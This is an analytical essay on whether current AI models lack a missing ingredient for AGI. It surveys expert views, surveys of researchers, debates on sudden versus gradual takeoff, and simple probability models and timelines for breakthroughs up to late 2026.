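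OpenAI revived the argument when it released Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the AGI Era With Release of GPT-6 Astra* quotes his prediction that people would look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time". Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* notes that the company did not officially adopt his view. Some academics have gone further than OpenAI. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego describes a comment in *Nature* in which four of the university's faculty members argue that AGI has already arrived.

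Brockman's judgement is hard to reconcile with the definition in OpenAI's charter, because by October OpenAI's agents were still failing more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. The evidence from ARC-AGI-3 is strong but narrower. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says the model effectively reached human-level performance on that benchmark, but the Foundation does not claim that this makes it an AGI. Goertzel's missing creative spark and Bach's complaint about how much data models need are different kinds of objection. A very productive worker could lack a creative spark, and a company might not care how much data a model needs.

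Many of these disagreements would disappear if people reported a system's level of performance. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) proposes a scale on which a system that is general but only as good as an unskilled person counts as "emerging AGI". A "competent" AGI must match at least the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. On that scale, the chatbots of 2023 were already emerging AGIs, which is close to what Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed. Marcus and Davis could still deny that those chatbots were competent AGIs.

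### Hassabis's one or two breakthroughs

Demis Hassabis takes a position between these camps. Kantrowitz (2026) interviewed him in January 2026, while he still led Google DeepMind, for *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*. Hassabis thought AGI probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs, and suggested continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows, and better long-term reasoning and planning. In interviews during 2025 he had also mentioned world models and consistency, since the same model could solve olympiad problems and then fail at much easier ones. He accepted that scaling up existing ideas might be enough. He was sure that large foundation models, the kind behind current chatbots, would be a key component of AGI, but not that they would be the only one.

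This view is less cautious than the weak scaling hypothesis that Gwern attributed to DeepMind in 2020. Gwern expected the company to spend another decade or two reproducing the brain piece by piece. Within two years it had built Chinchilla, Flamingo and Gato, and by 2026 Hassabis was treating a single large model as the base for any further pieces.

Hassabis's list contains more items than "one or two", so he presumably thinks a single breakthrough could supply several of them. Continual learning, memory and efficient context windows look like one problem. He says the brain keeps only what is important. A system that could decide what was worth keeping, and store it in a form it could use later, would have made progress on all three.

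Planning might partly belong with them, because a plan that lasts for months depends on remembering what has already failed. Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games much better when its harness let it keep its earlier reasoning, so its planning failures there were at least partly caused by a lack of memory.

But memory doesn't explain every failure. METR's models could keep all their work on a new AI evaluation in the context window and still produced nothing useful. In people, too, planning can fail without severe amnesia. In 1991 the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal-lobe damage who did well on intelligence tests but had great trouble organising a few shopping errands. None had amnesia like Henry Molaison's. A model isn't divided up as a brain is, so this comparison is only suggestive.

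A more direct test is to supply one item and see whether the others improve. Better memory clearly helped Astra with games, but the scratchpad in *Beyond pass@1* made most models worse at long tasks. For now, Hassabis's list seems likely to contain at least two separate problems: keeping what a system has learned and deciding what to do.

His definition of AGI requires much more than the list would supply. In the same interview he said that an AGI would have to be able to invent a theory like general relativity or a completely new genre of art, and to match elite athletes in physical skill. Solving a famous problem such as the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't be enough, because he thinks coming up with an important conjecture is much harder than proving one. Hassabis didn't explain how better memory and planning would produce that kind of originality. He may expect it to come from scaling, or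 it may be a further gap that he hasn't counted.

### Hybrids and dead ends

Marcus thinks neural networks can be part of an AGI but are not a sufficient foundation for one. He thinks it also needs a way to manipulate symbols, which are explicit representations that a program can combine by exact rules. A network learns that 7 + 5 is 12 from many examples, whereas a calculator applies a rule that works for every number. In 2023, he and Davis thought generative models' weak planning and invented facts strongly suggested that some key ingredients did not exist yet.

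Agüera y Arcas and Norvig replied to this kind of criticism by asking whether it was about how a system must work or what it can do. If a system passes a good test of reasoning, they saw no reason to also require it to contain a particular kind of symbol. They added that networks can learn symbolic representations for themselves, and that in theory a network can approximate any function a computer can calculate. The theoretical point doesn't settle much, because training may not find the right weights, but it does mean that Marcus needs evidence that networks fail and can't rely on their nature alone.

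Evidence since then has favored hybrids. Models became far more reliable at arithmetic when they could run programs, and people trust Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis because symbolic programs checked it. In July 2025 Marcus claimed that models which call on such programs had vindicated him. Supporters of scaling can reply that nobody had to design symbols into the network. Developers trained a general model and gave it a general tool, which fits Sutton's lesson. Hassabis is also interested in hybrids and cites AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search procedure. Marcus was probably right that exact symbolic computation would be valuable, but adding it turned out to be fairly easy, so it is a poor explanation of what systems with such tools still lack.

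LeCun is harsher. He regards language models as a dead end for reaching human-level AI and has advised students who want to build it not to work on them. Besides the objections that led him to world models, he has argued in talks that errors must accumulate in any system that writes one token at a time, much as they did in the early agents. But this argument assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, and reasoning models often do.

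This doesn't refute LeCun's whole position. Recovery is easiest where a model can recognise an error, as in mathematics and code, and a robot that drops a glass can't undo the mistake. He could also be right that another kind of model would learn about the physical world more efficiently. But "dead end" implies that further work on language models won't lead much closer to AGI, and that is hard to reconcile with their progress since 2022. Hassabis rejects the phrase, though he agrees with LeCun that something is probably missing.

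### What AI researchers think

The best-known survey on the question comes from a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society (AAAI, 2025). The report, written by a panel of 24 experts, includes a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those who answered the question on AGI, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce it. About 60% of respondents also thought AI would need symbolic methods to reason as well as people do, which is closer to Marcus's position than to Amodei's.

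The 76% may be based on far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31% chose the questions on embodied AI. If the same share chose the AGI questions, about 147 people answered them and about 112 of those doubted scaling. People who choose a topic may also have stronger opinions about it. And academics seldom have access to the largest training runs, although they have less reason than company employees to expect scaling to succeed.

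The survey question covered all current approaches, not just language models, and was only about scaling them up. A respondent could have answered "very unlikely" whether they thought AGI needed one modest addition to a language model or thought the whole field had to start again. Commentators often lose these distinctions by shortening the result to a claim that language models can't become AGI.

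The panel itself thought many things were missing. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists them as long-term planning, continual learning, structured memory of past events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. Francesca Rossi, who led the panel, told IBM's *Beyond big models* that models would have to truly understand and not just predict. But Gwern argues that sufficiently good prediction requires understanding, so contrasting the two doesn't answer him. A critic would have to show that prediction stops improving before it requires understanding, or that a model can keep predicting well without understanding.

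Progress since the survey has been uneven across the panel's list. The time horizons that METR measures have grown many times longer, which suggests that agents have become much better at carrying out long plans. Models still normally keep the same weights after deployment, and robots still have trouble with long physical tasks. It isn't obvious how much of this should count against the 76%, because the panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as the first reasoning models were appearing. Much of the later progress would count as scaling if "current AI approaches" included those models, but as the result of a new method if the phrase meant models like GPT-4.

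## What a missing ingredient means for forecasts

Believing that current systems lack an ingredient changes forecasts of when AGI will arrive and how suddenly. If the gaps are closing gradually, a forecaster can measure the rate and extend the trend. But if AGI depends on one missing ingredient, scores on today's measures can improve for years without indicating when anyone will find it. AGI could then arrive suddenly after that discovery, because everything else would already be in place.

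The total score that Hendrycks and colleagues gave rose from 27 for GPT-4 to 57 for GPT-5 in 29 months, or about 12 points a year. At that rate, a model would reach 100 in early 2029. But three of the ten abilities (memory storage, memory retrieval and speed) did not improve, so a forecaster who extended each ability's trend separately would conclude that AGI will never arrive. Two models are too few to support either forecast, but the choice between the forecasts depends mainly on whether AGI needs a high total or all ten abilities.

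### Whether the last piece would cause a jump

The best-known argument for a jump comes from human evolution. The ancestors of people and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and the two species still have similar brains, yet only people build power stations. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* explains that some people infer from this that intelligence has a "secret sauce", and that whoever gets it can advance very quickly. On this argument, an AI company might need only a small change to produce a similar jump, as evolution did.

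In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that continuous progress was more likely than a sudden takeoff. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of AGI is easier to build than AGI itself, so somebody will build it first, and it will already have transformed the world by the time AGI arrives. He predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a sudden takeoff about one chance in three.

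In reply to the chimpanzee argument, Christiano says that evolution selected for offspring, not usefulness, and a slight gift for science would hardly have helped a chimpanzee have more offspring. A trait that isn't being selected for can change abruptly while the selected trait changes smoothly. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expects it to improve more steadily. A participant in a later discussion compared this to a physics student whose ability in abstract algebra seems to jump when they take it up, but only because years of physics prepared them to learn it quickly.

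He argued against the idea of a secret sauce on the grounds that few technologies have depended on a single insight, and that earlier AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights. He also argued that if the ability to learn anything is so valuable, developers will accept a slow and expensive version as soon as they can get one, so the ability will first appear in a weak system.

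The ingredients developers have added since 2022 mostly fit the second reply. Users could prompt PaLM to write out its reasoning more than two years before OpenAI released o1, and AutoGPT was a very poor agent long before good ones existed. METR's time horizons grew fairly steadily throughout. But scores on ARC-AGI-1 jumped when o3 arrived, so the same ingredient can evidently produce a jump on one measure and a smooth curve on another.

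Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed *Takeoff speeds* point by point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, objected that a design with 95% of the right ideas may have far less than 95% of the effect. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. Small differences can also have large effects in a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average but grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 rounds if each leads to 1.001.

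Yudkowsky also thought it hardly mattered what evolution had been selecting for. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so if people gained so many abilities at once, some small change to an ape's brain must be able to produce them. This is a good argument that such changes exist for apes, but weaker evidence about generative models, which have very different strengths and weaknesses. Yudkowsky accepted that their training might follow a smoother path.

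In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo divided Christiano's reply about chimpanzees into two claims and gave each a rough probability. He gave 50% to the first, that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along. He gave 30% to the second, that developers will continually pursue whatever makes AI more capable, because he thought they might look in the wrong direction for years while computing power accumulates. One reader pointed out that if Christiano needs both claims, his reply has only about a 15% chance of being right. Ngo had changed his view only slightly, because he was unsure that these were the right claims to judge.

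Ngo also cites research suggesting that culture becomes much more useful once animals copy each other accurately. If the chance of copying a skill correctly rises from 90% to 95%, the chain of learners who pass it on becomes twice as long on average. Human culture might therefore have begun to grow quickly because people became slightly better at imitation, without any new mental faculty. By the same arithmetic, a small gain in an AI agent's reliability can greatly improve its results on long tasks. So a jump in results wouldn't prove that somebody had found a missing ingredient.

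Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump had causes specific to evolution. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die, and their genes change only slightly from one generation to the next. A species that began to pass on its learning would therefore gain enormously. AI training has no such bottleneck, because every copy of a model gets everything stored in its weights. However, most of what a model picks up during use is lost, so those who think continual learning is the missing ingredient could argue that it would similarly let models pass on what they learn.

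Steven Byrnes has made a more recent case for a jump. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet discovered, and he cites the human brain as proof that it exists. He expects that making a system built on this core useful at all would be only slightly easier than making it superintelligent, so people would have little time to take warning from weak versions. A reader replied in the comments that modern language models took many years to develop, even though a 30-page guide could explain much of their core. Developers might also combine a new method with language models, which would make the transition more gradual.

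Patel has a different reason to doubt that the first company to make progress on continual learning would pull far ahead of its rivals. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he predicts that one company will get partial results, and that competitors will use the feature to work out how it operates, then copy and improve it. Companies once expected data from chatbot users to give the leader a growing advantage, but competition has become fiercer. He suspects that poached staff, rumours and reverse engineering explain this. His argument only concerns one company's lead, though, so all the leading companies could still make the jump within a few months of each other.

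Smooth progress can also have abrupt effects. Patel notes that the best people contribute a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work. Models that match the median worker may therefore generate less revenue than people expect, while models that match the best could have an explosive impact.

A forecast of gradual progress can still be a forecast of fast progress. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses "discontinuous" only for a sudden step in what AI can do or in how fast it improves. A single process that keeps accelerating can be very fast without such a step. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares this to Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point on it is much higher than the one a millimetre away.

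*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, by Tom Davidson, estimates the time between AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, he gives a 50% chance that the gap is less than three years, 25% that it is less than one year, and about 10% that it is less than three months. He warns that these numbers aren't robust. So even if developers supply a missing ingredient gradually, an obviously limited system could be only a year or two from AGI.

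### How much time a new paradigm buys

People who think language models can't become AGI often conclude that AGI must be far off. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay by Alexander, accepts the premise for the sake of argument but disputes the conclusion. He asks how far back in AI's history researchers would have to go before starting in a new direction. They would probably keep neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. Critics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong with language models and the transformer, which date from 2017.

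Alexander then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so he expects an advance of that size in about nine more. For one as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he expects sixteen. His figures match the formula

chance of a new advance within t years = t / (t + T),

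where T is the time since the last one. With T = 9, the chance reaches 25% after three years, and with T = 16 it does so after about five. Needing a new paradigm is therefore compatible with a real chance of AGI by the early 2030s.

The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next advance as large as the transformer takes more than 27 years, and a 25% chance that one as large as deep learning takes more than 48. Alexander needs only the early part of the range, because he is arguing against dismissing the risk. Someone arguing for a late date could cite the late part just as fairly. The formula uses only the time since the last advance, so its forecasts can't be very precise.

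He gives several reasons to expect the next paradigm sooner than the rule suggests. The number of AI researchers is growing at an unprecedented rate. Most of the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT went into building larger models, and companies now have the computing power to scale up a new method quickly. He also thinks companies have little reason to risk new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale. If that improvement stopped, they would try the proposals they already had until one worked, and progress would continue from about the same point at about the same rate.

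That last step depends on one of those proposals being good enough, as one was for reasoning. If Byrnes is right that nobody has discovered the core of intelligence, it might not be among the proposals, and a stall could last much longer than a few months.

### A simple model of breakthroughs

The number of missing ingredients affects the date even more than the difficulty of any one of them. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random, one every five years on average, with the same chance of arriving in any month. The chance of at least k breakthroughs in t years is

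1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!),

where m = t/5 is the average number in that time. Over five years, m is 1. There is a 37% chance of no breakthrough, which leaves 63% for at least one. There is also a 37% chance of exactly one, which leaves 26% for at least two. Subtracting the 18% chance of exactly two leaves 8% for three or more.

| Breakthroughs that AGI needs | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 15 years |
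|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% | 95% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% | 80% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% | 58% |

Alexander's own list of landmarks roughly supports a rate of one every five years, but only if the count starts in 2010. He names modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and reasoning at the time of use (2024), so the gaps average a little under five years. Including the previous landmark on his list, the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, raises the average gap to about 14 years and lowers the chance of at least one breakthrough in five years to 30%. The later landmarks may also look more frequent because people remember recent advances in more detail.

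The rate may not stay constant either. Automated research could raise it, and if it doubled, the chances in the ten-year column would apply after five years. The remaining problems could equally be harder than the ones researchers have solved. Uncertainty about the rate can also change the forecast. If the rate is equally likely to be one breakthrough every two and a half years or one every ten years, the chance of at least one in five years is still 63%, but the chance of three doubles from 8% to 17%.

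The model also treats breakthroughs as a single stream and counts any of them toward the number needed. But AGI might need two particular breakthroughs, with separate groups working on each. If each takes five years on average and neither affects the other, the chance of having both within five years is 0.63 × 0.63, or 40%, instead of 26%. If AGI needs three, the chance is 25% instead of 8%. The chance would be higher still if one breakthrough made the next easier, as better memory might do for planning. A shortage of chips or a long halt to training would delay them all.

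The model assumes that forecasters know how many breakthroughs AGI needs, but nobody does. A person who thinks one, two and three are equally likely should give AGI about a 33% chance within five years. If that person adds an equal chance that nothing is missing, which the evidence can't yet rule out, the figure rises to 49%. The model also assumes that the last breakthrough produces AGI at once. If companies need two years to turn it into a working system, it has to come within the first three years, and the chance of AGI within five years falls to 45% if one breakthrough is needed and 12% if two are.

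### Ingredients that people have named since 2022

Another way to estimate how many ingredients are missing is to look at what happened after developers supplied the earlier candidates. The table shows when people proposed each ingredient in this debate, although several of the ideas are older. Deciding what counts as a working version takes some judgement.

| Ingredient | Who named it | Working version | What people said was missing next |
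|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Forum participant, April 2022 | Trained agents such as Deep Research, February 2025 | Judgement in work without a clear test |
| Code generation | The same participant, April 2022 | Programming agents such as Claude Code, February 2025 | Choosing which problems matter |
| Reasoning loop | The same participant, April 2022 | o1, September 2024 | Continual learning |
| Learning from few examples | Another forum participant, April 2022 | Astra, in small games only, September 2026 | Learning in messier settings |
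| World models | LeCun, 2022 | Partial versions only | Memory and other modules in LeCun's own design |
| Continual learning | Patel, June 2025 | None at human level | Further gaps that Patel expects but can't yet name |
| Consistency | Hassabis, 2025 | None | No successor yet |

AI enthusiasts often read this history as sceptics moving the goalposts. They say that sceptics name something a machine must do to count as intelligent, then choose something else once a machine does it. Patel accepts that this criticism is often fair but defends some of the changes. If someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that the work required more than he had realised.

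The difference between these readings is whether the final standard changed or only the list of things people thought would meet it. Patel's standard is economic, as OpenAI's has been since 2018. People who add requirements while keeping such a standard have learned something about the work. It is moving the goalposts to treat a test as proof of AGI and then reject it after a machine passes. Both have happened, but the economic standards were on record early, and AI systems still don't meet them.

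If hidden requirements keep turning up, forecasters should expect more of them. Developers have supplied good versions of the first three ingredients in the table, and none completed AGI by the demanding definitions. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, puts the chance that the next ingredient will complete AGI at 1/(3 + 2), or 20%. This estimate leaves out everything known about the candidates, and if the full list is finite, each addition leaves fewer to find. Still, people usually propose a missing ingredient with much more than 20% confidence.

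The table can also make progress look too easy. Developers took between two and three years to supply each of the first three ingredients, but that may underestimate the wait for continual learning, because averaging only the ingredients that have arrived leaves out the longer waits. Suppose people had named many ingredients in April 2022, and each arrived at a random time, after ten years on average. After four and a half years, about 36% would exist, and those would have taken only about two years on average. Anyone who studied them alone would expect the rest to take about a fifth as long as they really would.

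People may also be more likely to name an ingredient when engineers are already close to building it. Copilot, for example, was already writing simple code when the forum participant proposed code generation. By contrast, researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting more than 35 years ago, and counting from then, continual learning has already taken far longer than any of the ingredients that have been built.

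### The dates that forecasters give now

In December 2025 Hassabis said AGI might be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), and he gave the same range at Davos in January. By late spring he was saying 2030, plus or minus a year. In October 2026 he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine that it was two to three years away, which means 2028 or 2029. Between January and October, the middle of his range moved roughly four years closer, from about mid-2033 to spring 2029. Outlets disagree about some of his earlier figures, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

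Although his confidence had grown, in April he was still naming much the same problems, and by October nobody had built a system that could learn continually at a human level. Tom's Guide attributes his growing confidence partly to progress with autonomous agents. It also reports that he admitted using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously, so his dates may not be purely predictions.

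Under the simple model, Hassabis must expect breakthroughs to come faster. If AGI needs two, an even chance of having both within two and a half years requires one about every 18 months on average. If it needs only one, an average of three and a half years is enough. Either is possible, especially if he now expects scaling to contribute more. His definition of AGI may matter too. In January it included physical skill, whereas Free Press Journal describes his October definition as the full range of human cognitive abilities. Dropping the physical requirement would bring the date closer even without any progress.

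He has at least proposed a test that would be hard to reinterpret later. Developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A system that did this would show the originality he asks for, but perhaps not the ability to remember a colleague's instructions for a month.

In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) uses the definition of AGI that Hassabis gave in January and expects no AGI this decade. The two therefore disagree mainly about how soon researchers will find what is missing. Marcus doesn't say how quickly he expects them to find it, so his forecast is hard to check before 2030.

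Amodei, who doesn't think AGI needs a fundamentally new ingredient, predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. His latest date is therefore January 2028, which makes his forecast the easiest of these to prove wrong. Patel, who expects to keep finding new requirements, said in December 2025 that AGI would come in the next decade or two. A reader of his essay replied that if continual learning was 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, AI programmers might do most of that work in one to three years. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build one that has it.
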